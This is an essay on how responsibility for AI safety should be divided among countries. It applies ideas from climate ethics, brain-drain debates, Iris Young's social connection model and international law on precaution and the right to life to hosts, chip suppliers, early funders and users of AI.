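Money has not been enough to staff AI safety research. Beth Barnes heads METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. She told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed but couldn't find enough people, according to 金融界's Chinese summary of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

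A rich government could outbid METR for its staff, but that would not increase the number of safety researchers in the world. Its money does more good if it draws people from other kinds of AI work. Safety makes up about 2% of AI research, so it would roughly double if one in fifty of the other AI researchers moved into it. Most of those researchers live in countries with large AI communities, and their own governments and universities can reach them more easily than a foreign donor can.

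Suppose a doctor and a rich man with no medical training come across a car crash. He can pay for the ambulance, but only she can stop the victim's bleeding in the next ten minutes. If she leaves a thousand dollars on the car seat and drives away, she has failed in her duty, even if he would have done his part by leaving the same sum. Both have a duty because they can prevent a grave harm by making a moderate sacrifice. Her skill changes what the duty requires of her and makes her much harder to replace.

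*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the people and organisations that control advanced technology. On one view of human rights that the paper discusses, states have the first responsibility for their own residents. When a state fails, "waves of duty" spread outwards until they reach those most able to help, who may be the people controlling a technology that others need. The paper is about access to goods such as medicine, not safety research, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of help. A country with the only team able to test a dangerous system is in much the same position as a company with the only supply of a drug.

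People expect more of doctors partly because doctors have joined a profession with its own obligations. Canada has made no such pledge to look after the world's AI systems, so the comparison with the doctor supports only a duty based on being able to help.

Expertise can also create a duty to warn. A doctor on a train who recognises the signs of a stroke in a stranger ought to speak up, while passengers who see only a tired man do nothing wrong by staying silent. Britain is sometimes in the doctor's position. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and informs the British and allied governments about what the models can do. If the institute found that a model could help to shut down hospital networks, Britain would have a strong reason to warn Kenya too, while keeping back details that might help an attacker. The warning would take Britain little effort, whereas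 a wealthy country without testers would not know there was a danger to report.

### Dividing one project between two countries

Two countries can divide a duty between them, with one doing the work and the other paying for it. Suppose a project on monitoring AI agents needs 40 researchers for a year and costs $20 million, half for salaries and half for computing power. A rich country has a national income of $900 billion but only five people who could do the work. A research country has a national income of $300 billion and 200 such people.

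The research country should run the project, since it has the people. But its researchers would have to leave other work, such as teaching students, and the country would lose $4 million in benefits from that work on top of their salaries. This brings the full cost to $24 million. If the countries share it in proportion to their incomes, the rich country should bear three quarters.

| | Rich country | Research country |
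|---|---|---|
| Researchers provided | 0 | 40 |
| Lost benefits from other work | $0 | $4 million |
| Cash paid | $18 million | $2 million |
| Total cost | $18 million | $6 million |

The research country pays little cash because it has already given up part of its researchers' time. If it had to pay in proportion to its income and also provide the researchers for free, it would be worse off for having trained them.

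The example also shows how the two kinds of capacity differ. If the rich country refuses to pay, the research country can still run the project, although at four times its fair cost. If the research country refuses to take part, the rich country has a large budget but only five researchers. It would have to recruit another 35 from abroad, probably over several years and many of them from other safety projects. The research country therefore can't meet its duty with money alone unless someone else has researchers to spare. Germany's grant to LawZero partly fits the example, though Canada is also paying a large share.

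### What a state may ask of its researchers

A country with many AI researchers is more like the town where a doctor lives than like the doctor herself. The town can't order her to the scene of a crash, because she is a free person with a job. AI researchers are also free people with jobs, often at private companies. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in America, 41 now work for companies.

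Some states conscript doctors in wartime, but forcing researchers to work would be a poor way to get original research, even if it were fair to them. A state's duty is therefore to make the work possible and attractive. It can hire people, fund laboratories and doctoral places, and grant visas.

Britain's experience suggests that a government can attract scarce experts without matching private salaries. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers on controlling AI agents. The top of that range is less than half of METR's top salary, even with a technical allowance that nearly doubles the basic pay. The institute also offers early access to frontier models, plenty of computing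 power and influence on policy. It may take applicants of any nationality, though it strongly prefers people who would qualify for a counter-terrorism check.

These are the institute's own recruiting materials, so they don't show how many people turned it down. Still, a country doesn't need to persuade many people. If one in a hundred of the people Zeki counts in Canada took a job in AI safety, Canada would gain about 300 researchers, although not all of them would have the right skills. If few researchers accept such jobs, a government can cite their freedom to refuse as a good defence against the charge of neglect, but only if it made them serious offers.

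Recruitment can also do damage. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A government institute that hires the same professors adds to the problem by leaving fewer people to train new researchers. Joint posts would do less harm, because researchers could test models for the government and keep teaching.

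Visas raise a similar difficulty. In September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee for its main visa for skilled foreign workers, and Pal and colleagues expect such measures to send more AI workers elsewhere. A country that admits these workers increases its own capacity, but the world gains only if they can do work there that they could not have done in the country they left.

### When AI does the research

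AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the number of human experts a country has may come to matter less. According to 金融界, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. They asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If a system can do several months of a team's experiments in one night, a country's ability to help will depend more on which models it can use and how much computing power it has.

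Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Most computing power is in a few places, and the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. As machines take over more of the research, the ability to do it would depend more on computing power, so the duty that comes from that ability would shift towards the United States.

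Automation would also make money more useful. Japan can't quickly produce a thousand safety researchers, but it could rent many chips and run AI systems on them to do safety research. Expertise would then matter less as a separate ground for a duty. A rich country might still be unable to buy early access to the most capable systems, because their developers decide who may use them before release. Britain has such access, along with priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so it would have something scarce to contribute even if its researchers became less important.

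Human experts are still hard to do without. METR works closely with the leading developers, and in August 2026 Barnes still considered a shortage of people the main limit on its work. Safety research may also need human judgement for longer than other research does. If an AI system produces a method for controlling AI systems, somebody has to decide whether to trust the method, and a second, similar system's opinion would offer only limited reassurance.

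Nobody knows how long AI safety research will depend on human experts, so countries with expertise have a reason to contribute soon, just as a doctor at a roadside accident matters most before the ambulance arrives. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2031 or later, and by then AI could be doing most of the work. A government that takes this possibility seriously should spend more on helping experienced researchers move into AI safety now, and less on new doctoral places.

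### Who paid for the expertise?

Rich countries did not pay for all the expertise they now have. In 2025, people who took their first degrees in India made up 19% of the AI workforce in the United States and a third of the AI workforce in the United Arab Emirates, according to Pal and colleagues. India also had the largest net loss of AI authors and inventors among the countries in Zeki's data. If Indian taxpayers helped to educate researchers who now work in the United States or Canada, perhaps those countries owe India something in return.

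Philosophers writing about brain drain have mostly asked what the country losing people may do. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor country may sometimes require skilled workers to serve for a short time before they leave, or to pay a tax afterward, if they knew the terms before they began training and other conditions are met. Her co-author, Michael Blake, replies that people have a right to leave and that a country's need for their skills gives it no authority to keep them. The debate usually concerns doctors and nurses, so applying it to AI researchers extends it.

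Both Brock's and Blake's positions can support a duty on the receiving country. If Brock is right, India has a claim to some return on what it spent on training its engineers, and a country that got them for nothing could fairly help to meet that claim. Blake denies that India may hold on to its engineers, so if he is right, any remedy has to come from elsewhere, and the country that gained them is an obvious candidate. But Blake's position also allows the simpler conclusion that the engineers made a free choice and nobody owes India anything. To reject that conclusion, one has to add that it is unfair to profit from another country's public spending without sharing the cost, at least when the other country is much poorer.

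The size of any debt is hard to judge. The Indian state of Karnataka advertises a median salary of $12,000 for software professionals, compared with about $131,000 for American developers, so those who leave may gain enormously and can send money home. American and Canadian universities often pay for the doctorates that turn graduates into researchers, a contribution that is missed when researchers are counted by where they took their first degree. Some people also go back, such as Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, in China.

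China now keeps most of its AI researchers. Of the 2025 NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, 68% worked there, compared with about a third in 2019. India has a stronger complaint about brain drain than China, and a small, poor country has a stronger one still if it loses the few people who could have tested AI systems for its government. Canada could also make a mild complaint, since more AI authors and inventors left than arrived in 2025.

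What a receiving country owes should match what the emigrants' home country lost. If emigration leaves a government unable to judge whether an AI system is safe for its hospitals, a research grant in Montreal does little to make up for that loss. Sharing test results, training the government's regulators, or creating paid posts that let emigrants work for it from abroad would help more.

### From a share in the benefits to protection from the harms

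AI expertise also depends on work that no single country paid for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a "global tree of knowledge", the ideas and methods that people have built up over thousands of years and are still adding to. They use it, along with several other arguments, to argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from a second claim, that somebody must control the technology's risks. They think the second claim is probably also true but don't set out to prove it. Two of their arguments can be extended to support it.

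One argument is about the luck of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and argue that more fortunate people and states have a responsibility to make things fairer. Widening access to technology is a powerful way to do this because technology strongly affects what people can earn and learn.

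Birthplace also affects how well people are protected from AI. A hospital in Toronto can call on a national cybersecurity agency when criminals use an AI system to attack it, while a clinic in rural Malawi may have nobody to call. The argument from luck therefore supports helping badly protected countries defend themselves, just as it supports sharing AI's benefits. It gives much less support to research on loss of control, because it rests on some people being worse off than others, and if an AI system killed everyone, Canadians and Malawians would suffer the same fate.

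Sceptics deny that unfair luck creates any duty. They hold that if I haven't wronged you, I owe you nothing merely because you were born somewhere poorer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh associate this view with the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. They reply that people give fairness a lot of weight in ordinary life, and that luck need not be the only source of the duty.

Another source of the duty is that AI expertise depends on other people's work. Scientists take part in a practice shared across generations, and those who draw on its common knowledge should give something back. AI breakthroughs also depend on people working now, including the miners who dig up rare earths and the teachers who educate future engineers. They should get a fair return for their contribution.

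Nozick held that simply receiving a public benefit doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers collect knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, whereas a passer-by who enjoys music from an open window only receives a benefit. They also address the objection that a fisherman on a remote island has contributed nothing to AI. They reply that nobody can trace everyone's contribution, so the best practical course is to make sure that all people benefit.

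The argument from contribution seems stronger when applied to safety. Villagers who help build a dam may have a claim to some of its electricity, though how much is debatable, but they have a much clearer claim that the dam should not burst and drown them. Similarly, if a Congolese miner is owed a share of the gains from AI because his work helped make it possible, he has at least as good a claim that those who build it should protect him from its dangers. Cheap access to a chatbot would not satisfy that claim.

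The villagers' complaint is mainly against the people who build and run the dam, who in the case of AI are the frontier developers and the states that govern them. An engineer from the next valley who learned from the same books, but had no part in the dam, ought to warn the villagers if she sees a crack, because she can recognise one. It is harder to argue that she owes them this because of the books, since almost every skilled trade draws on shared knowledge, and that doesn't give everyone in those trades a duty to protect the villagers. The argument from shared knowledge applies more strongly to a country whose researchers used that knowledge to help design AI, or whose investors now profit from it.

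## Do countries that helped build AI, or profit from it, owe more?

A country's past dealings with AI could add to what it owes in two ways. Under the contribution principle, which environmental lawyers know as "polluter pays", those who caused a problem should bear its cost. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from what caused the problem should bear it. The two principles usually apply to the same people, since most polluters pollute for profit, but not always. For example, a tannery might foul a river, sell cheap leather to a shoemaker and then go bankrupt. The tannery caused the damage but can't pay for it. The shoemaker polluted nothing, but his leather was cheap because the tannery dumped its waste, so the beneficiary-pays principle applies to him.

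Philosophers have developed both principles mainly for climate change. The contribution principle is attractive there because people who expect to pay for the damage they cause will cause less of it, and because it seems unfair to keep the gains from an activity while leaving strangers with the damage. Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, points out that a principle can determine who must pay, how much, or both. For example, one could hold that only contributors must pay but that the richest contributors must pay the most, which adds the ability-to-pay principle.

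Countries stand in at least four different relations to the dangers of AI:

| Position | Examples | Contribution to the danger | Gain from AI | Control today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of frontier developers | United States, China, Britain | Permits and supports the building of the most capable systems | Profits, tax, military power | Strong, but partial in Britain |
| Supplier of chips and machines | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Sells developers what they can't do without | Export earnings | Some, through export licences |
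| Funder of the early science | Canada | Paid for research that developers later used | Some companies and jobs | Almost none over old research |
| Rich user | Norway | Helps to pay for further development | Better services, returns on shares | Over its own purchases and investments |

A country can both supply AI companies and develop AI itself. South Korea sells memory chips to American companies and also produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

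### Hosts and the duty not to endanger

A farmer who keeps a bull has to fence it in. He can't put off mending the fence until his neighbours agree to share the cost, and if he can't afford a fence, he must give up the bull. A neighbour who helps him mend the fence is giving aid, and she may reasonably stop when the work becomes too much for her. The farmer's duty is stricter, as duties not to harm usually are.

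Countries that host frontier developers are more like contributors to AI risk than bystanders. The United States gives its developers government contracts, permission to export and the protection of its courts, and people in other countries bear part of the risk. If it owes those people safeguards, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that Japan spends little on safety research, or that American taxpayers have other needs.

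Exposing others to risk isn't always wrong. Airlines expose people on the ground to the risk of falling wreckage, but few of those people have grounds for complaint, because the risk is tiny, airlines take the obvious precautions and almost everyone gains from air travel. A host wrongs people abroad only if it exposes them to a risk that it can't justify to them. AI's benefits help justify the risk, but they don't justify skipping a cheap precaution, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, since people would get nearly all of those benefits with the test.

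Some harm from AI has already begun. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to try to compromise American government systems. But most of the harm people fear, including the worst disasters, hasn't happened yet. The contribution principle might therefore seem not to apply yet, because a polluter pays to clean up a mess that already exists.

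In *The future of AI in our hands?*, one of the few works to apply climate principles to AI, Persson and Hedlund (2021) accept that guiding AI is mostly not about repairing past damage. They suggest counting the risks people create as well as the harms they have already done. On this view, companies and governments probably have more responsibility than most individuals. Persson and Hedlund are mainly interested in what individuals owe, so comparing states extends their idea.

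Ordinary moral judgements support counting risks as well as harms. If two people drive home drunk and only one of them hits a cyclist, both have wronged the other people on the road. Waiting for the harm would also make the contribution principle useless in the worst cases, because nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes that when an AI system does a modest harm of a kind linked to an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the larger risk before the catastrophe happens.

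### Companies build the models, but states can stop them

Officials in Washington could reply that private companies create the risk and should take responsibility for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries on who is responsible for addressing AI's risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts considered only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, and rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

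Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (its skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The experts gave one score covering all three. Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received medians in that range on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

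The experts evidently didn't think that blaming companies makes governments less responsible. One rated governments above companies, reasoning that protecting the public is ultimately a government's job. But the scores are weak evidence about what any particular country owes. A government could score 5 because it has the power to act, even if it did nothing to cause the danger, and the ratings don't separate the United States from countries with no frontier developer. The sample also leaned heavily towards the rich world, with 79% of the experts coming from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely moral ones, which more data wouldn't resolve.

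Host states' power over their companies is a better reason to hold them responsible. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls, Brookings reports. A government whose order can make a model unavailable worldwide can't claim that it has no control over its companies' products.

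Host states also prevent other countries from protecting themselves against dangers where they arise. Kenya can't send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. Because the United States claims sole authority over what happens in Texas, it takes on responsibility for making sure that activity there doesn't endanger Kenyans, much as international law holds.

The Delphi panel's forecasts suggest that hosts are not doing this job well. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record as forecasters and may be more worried than most of their peers, so the exact figures deserve little trust.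 But if the experts are even roughly right about the difference, the extra risk is unjustified, because hosts could reduce it with practical, cost-effective precautions and are not doing so.

A host country could meet part of its duty by making companies pay for the harm their models cause. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), a frontier developer would be liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused, and victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective. If several developers had contributed to the model, victims could claim the full sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide it according to how directly each had caused the harm. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to be careful, but it couldn't replace the country's own duty, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns.

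China has the same duty as the United States. But Chinese developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model once copies are on computers around the world, so China has to take its precautions before release.

Britain's position is harder to classify because an American company, Alphabet, controls Google DeepMind. Britain can regulate research done in London and products sold to British users. But it can't stop Alphabet from training a model in the United States, and if its rules were much stricter than American ones, Alphabet could move the London research there. Britain has the farmer's duty for the work it can control. For the rest, it can only press Alphabet and the American government to act.

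### Suppliers of chips and machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of those chips. South Korea supplies fast memory, and Japan supplies wafers, chemicals and production equipment. Without these countries, American developers would struggle to train their next models.

That doesn't yet make the suppliers responsible for the danger. Frontier research also depends on the people who grow the engineers' food, and nobody blames them for its risks. A supplier comes closer to sharing responsibility when it knows about the danger and its customer can't buy elsewhere. For example, a dealer who sells a farmer the only bull in the district, after seeing his broken fence, bears some responsibility if the bull escapes.

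ASML, much like the dealer, can't use the usual excuse that someone else would have made the sale, although a Japanese chemical company with foreign competitors may be able to. Still, the Dutch duty is weaker than the American one, because it arises only if the buyers or their governments fail to take proper precautions, and because chips made with ASML's machines are also used in hospitals and weather forecasting. Without stopping exports, the Netherlands could ask what safety tests the eventual users of the chips carry out, and make some export licences depend on the answer. It has the means to do this because it already requires licences, on security grounds, for exports of ASML's most advanced machines.

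Supplier countries have less freedom than one would expect from their market shares. American export rules reach some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, and Europe, Japan and South Korea depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings advises these countries not to use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Taiwan, which relies on American support against China, could hardly risk one. These constraints are good reasons for suppliers to act together and ask for modest safeguards, but they don't excuse a supplier that never asks about safety.

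The Delphi panel also gave comparatively low responsibility scores to companies that provide computing power, cloud services and data. These companies are close to chipmakers in the supply chain but do different work. Saeri and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement about them to different views on how much distant causes should count.

### Canada and the excuse of ignorance

Canada paid for some of the science behind today's AI when few others would. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it began supporting a small programme on neural networks, a method that most computer scientists had given up on. Hinton led the programme, and Yoshua Bengio took part. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by such a margin that much of the field turned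 to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Google bought their company the following year.

If this research helped to create a danger, Canada can plead excusable ignorance, meaning it couldn't reasonably have known. Writers on climate ethics commonly say that this excuse stopped being valid for greenhouse gas emissions in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. The date is debatable because, as Heyward notes, scientists had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures as early as 1896, and the American government received warnings in the 1960s.

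It is also debatable when ignorance of AI's risks stopped being an excuse. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, but a Canadian official in 2004 could reasonably have ignored him, since neural networks then did little more than tasks such as reading handwriting. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio both signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that by that November, dozens of countries, including Canada, China and the United States, had committed to cooperating more closely on AI's risks. After that, none of them could plausibly plead ignorance, so the excuse covers the 2004 grants but not Canada's 2026 investment in Cohere.

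People who cause harm in ignorance may still owe something. If you knock a stranger over by accident, you ought to help her up. The philosophers Simon Caney and Derek Bell think that ignorant polluters should pay, but no more than they gained from polluting. Heyward thinks this cap is misplaced, because someone who cared about having hurt another person would do what she reasonably could to make up for it, however little she had gained. If a company unknowingly causes $100 million of damage, gains $5 million from it and could comfortably pay $20 million, Caney and Bell would charge it $5 million and Heyward would charge it $20 million. Canada would likewise owe more on Heyward's view than on theirs, because the largest profits from deep learning went to companies elsewhere.

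But it is doubtful that Canada caused harm in the relevant sense. It paid researchers to find things out and publish them. Years later, companies in other countries decided what to build with the results and how carefully, knowing much more about the dangers. Holding Canada responsible for their decisions wouldn't make anyone more careful, since nobody can avoid consequences they can't foresee, and it might well discourage governments from funding basic science. If Canada must answer for the dangers of deep learning, it should also get some credit for the benefits, such as the tumours that deep learning has helped doctors find. The early grants therefore add little to what Canada owes, and matter more because they helped give Canada the expertise it has now.

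### Countries that mainly use AI

Norway has no frontier AI developer and makes no advanced chips. But its offices and hospitals use AI, and its sovereign wealth fund holds stock in thousands of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, whose shares have risen greatly during the AI boom. Do these gains oblige Norway to contribute more to AI safety?

Many philosophers doubt that people owe anything for benefits they received innocently. Axel Gosseries argues that people who gain from a wrong they took no part in are merely lucky, and owe no more than people who are lucky in other ways. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, replies with a story about three café owners. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave gains customers because lightning has made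 a tree outside his café unusually beautiful. When Clare learns the truth, she seems to have a reason to compensate Betty that Dave doesn't have. Duus-Otterstrom argues that this is because immoral plans shouldn't succeed, and Andrew's plan succeeds if Clare keeps the money.

Most uses of AI differ from Clare's windfall. A Norwegian hospital that buys transcription software pays the asking price and takes nothing from anyone. The beneficiary-pays principle applies only to benefits that come from an injustice, as Duus-Otterstrom accepts, so it would cover only the part of the hospital's gain that came from one. There might be such a part if the software arrived sooner because its developer had skipped safety tests, but nobody knows how large it is. The Norwegian fund has a weaker defence because it chooses its shares, takes part of the profit from whatever risks the companies run, and can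 vote at their meetings.

Even if Norway ought to give up some of its gains, it wouldn't follow that the money should go to AI safety. Duus-Otterstrom concedes that the case for giving up an unjust benefit is stronger than the case for giving it to particular victims. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, avoids the question of debt. Under it, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits for the general good.

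Heyward suspects that the beneficiary-pays principle is often redundant in climate ethics, because those who contributed to climate change already owe something for what they did, and rich countries already owe something because they can afford it. The principle seems redundant for Norway too, which is so rich that it would owe a good deal even if it had never profited from AI.

Poor countries benefit from AI too, but this doesn't necessarily make them debtors, and it doesn't cancel what the hosts owe them. A nurse in rural Kenya who consults an AI system about a difficult case gains from it. Yet as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes about emissions, people can benefit and still be very poor, and making them pay could push them below a decent standard of living. Nor does providing a benefit excuse a wrong, just as a mining company that builds a village school still may not poison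 the village well. Poor countries also bear more than their share of some of the harm. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, found that damage from mining, water use and electronic waste is concentrated in places where minerals come from and in low- and middle-income countries.

### Responsibility without blame

The claims against suppliers, early funders and users look rather weak when considered one at a time. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this happens whenever we look for culprits behind a harm that thousands or millions of people produce together. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is the clothing industry. A retailer orders shirts from an importer, who orders them from an exporter, who hires a contractor, who divides the work among small factories. The American chain J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers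 in over 80 countries. A factory owner who pays too little can say, perhaps truthfully, that competitors would ruin him if he paid more.

Under the usual approach, which Young calls the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if their actions caused it and they have no excuse. Young keeps this model for cases such as managers who break labour laws. She adds a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it. Finding one participant guilty doesn't clear the others. People can share responsibility even if they followed all the accepted rules, because the fault may lie in normal practice. Since the harm is still going on, the aim is mainly to change the future. Nobody can measure exactly how much each participant contributed, and nobody can change the system alone, so they have to do it together.

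AI development has a similar structure. Developers say they can't slow down because their rivals would overtake them, and American officials say the same about China. Investors back whoever is ahead, ASML fills its orders, and Norwegian offices buy the best model they can afford. All of them are behaving normally by the standards of business and politics, but together they sustain a race that many of them consider dangerous. On Young's account, the Netherlands, Canada and Norway share responsibility for changing the conditions of that race, and nobody has to show which disaster a particular machine, grant or purchase would cause.

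Billions of people now face a danger from AI over which they have no say. This is at least close to what Young meant by structural injustice, which by her definition includes putting large groups of people under "a systematic threat of domination or deprivation". She wrote about injustices that already existed, and the worst harms from AI may never occur, but people can live under a threat that is never carried out.

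On Young's model, responsibility grows with the power to influence the outcome, so the Netherlands has more of it than Norway. In October 2025 Bengio said that "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence", according to Hemmadi. Canada's size would be a good excuse if it had to fix the problem alone, but on this model it is a reason to look for partners, which Bengio went on to recommend.

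Some critics think Young is too lenient on the guilty. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the culpability of American voters, who re-elected George W. Bush and so chose to continue the war in Iraq. With AI, the American government might excuse itself as one participant among many in a race that nobody controls. Young can answer that she never meant to replace the liability model. A host country that could stop a dangerous release and doesn't is to blame for it, however many others helped to build the industry.

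Young also leaves open how much each participant must do. She admits that most of us take part in more unjust systems than we could work to change, and a government could use this as an excuse for neglecting any one of them. The Netherlands would struggle to use that excuse for AI, because probably few other dangerous industries depend on a single Dutch company for an essential machine.

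## Have states already accepted such a duty in law or by promise?

A government can dismiss a moral argument more easily than a duty it has already accepted. No treaty specifies how much any country must spend on AI safety. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no specific provision on human extinction. Any legal duty states already have to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore have to come from older, more general rules.

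Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, attempt this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but nobody can rule it out.
2. Under the precautionary principle, which is a general principle of international law, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm.
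3. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
4. Therefore, states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Is precaution a rule of law?

The precautionary principle emerged in environmental law in the 1980s, after governments had waited for proof of harm and found that the damage was irreversible. In climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador warned against waiting for proof, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that when there is a threat of irreversible damage, uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

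Druzin and colleagues need the precautionary principle to apply beyond the environment. They note that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use it, and that the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns. But several of the legal authorities they cite count against their argument. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary rule. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has been more favourable. In 2011 it saw a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2024 it held that states must apply a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. Both opinions, however, were about the marine environment.

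Customary law consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Precaution may well have reached that status in environmental law, but applying it to AI is still only an argument by analogy. The analogy is persuasive, since it would be odd for the law to require caution about a chemical that might poison people but not about software that might help someone make it. But caution about advanced AI can't become customary law until states generally treat it as a legal requirement, and few have done so.

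Lawyers also disagree about what the principle requires where it does apply. On a weak reading, it only permits caution. If Canada banned untested American models and the United States complained of a trade barrier, Canada could cite a WTO ruling on asbestos, which lets governments rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists. On the stronger reading that Druzin and colleagues defend, a state breaks the law if it does nothing about a serious danger. They would prefer to make developers show that a model is safe before releasing it, but they concede that this reading has too little international support. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in 2010, when it ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

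The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that AI's benefits are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein would still want governments to choose the cheapest precautions that work.

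### The right to life

The right to life is a firmer basis for the duty. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it, and the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, takes this to mean that states must guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats". The committee says a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Its examples of threats include disease and damage to the environment, so the threat need not come from a person. Human rights law also requires states to control companies, though it places no direct duties on the companies themselves.

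In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible. The court requires states to regulate how dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised, and to make safety measures compulsory for whoever runs them. Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI. They argue that states must keep assessing the risks, pass laws that deter developers from endangering life, and investigate and prosecute if a system kills people, but they leave the detailed rules open.

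AI is a harder case than the rubbish tip because experts disagree about whether the worst danger exists. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to that person's life. The risk of human extinction from AI might not meet this test. Druzin and colleagues reply that the law now covers less certain threats to society at large. They cite a complaint against Australia by people from the Torres Strait Islands, in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away.

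That case supports them less than it seems to. The committee found in 2022 that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years could use this reasoning to support a duty, since governments would then have very little time.

### Does the duty stop at the border?

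The covenant requires each state to protect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee thinks either condition is enough. It also holds that a state must control companies based in its territory if their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. If the two bodies are right, the United States has some duty to protect a patient in Nairobi from harm caused by American AI.

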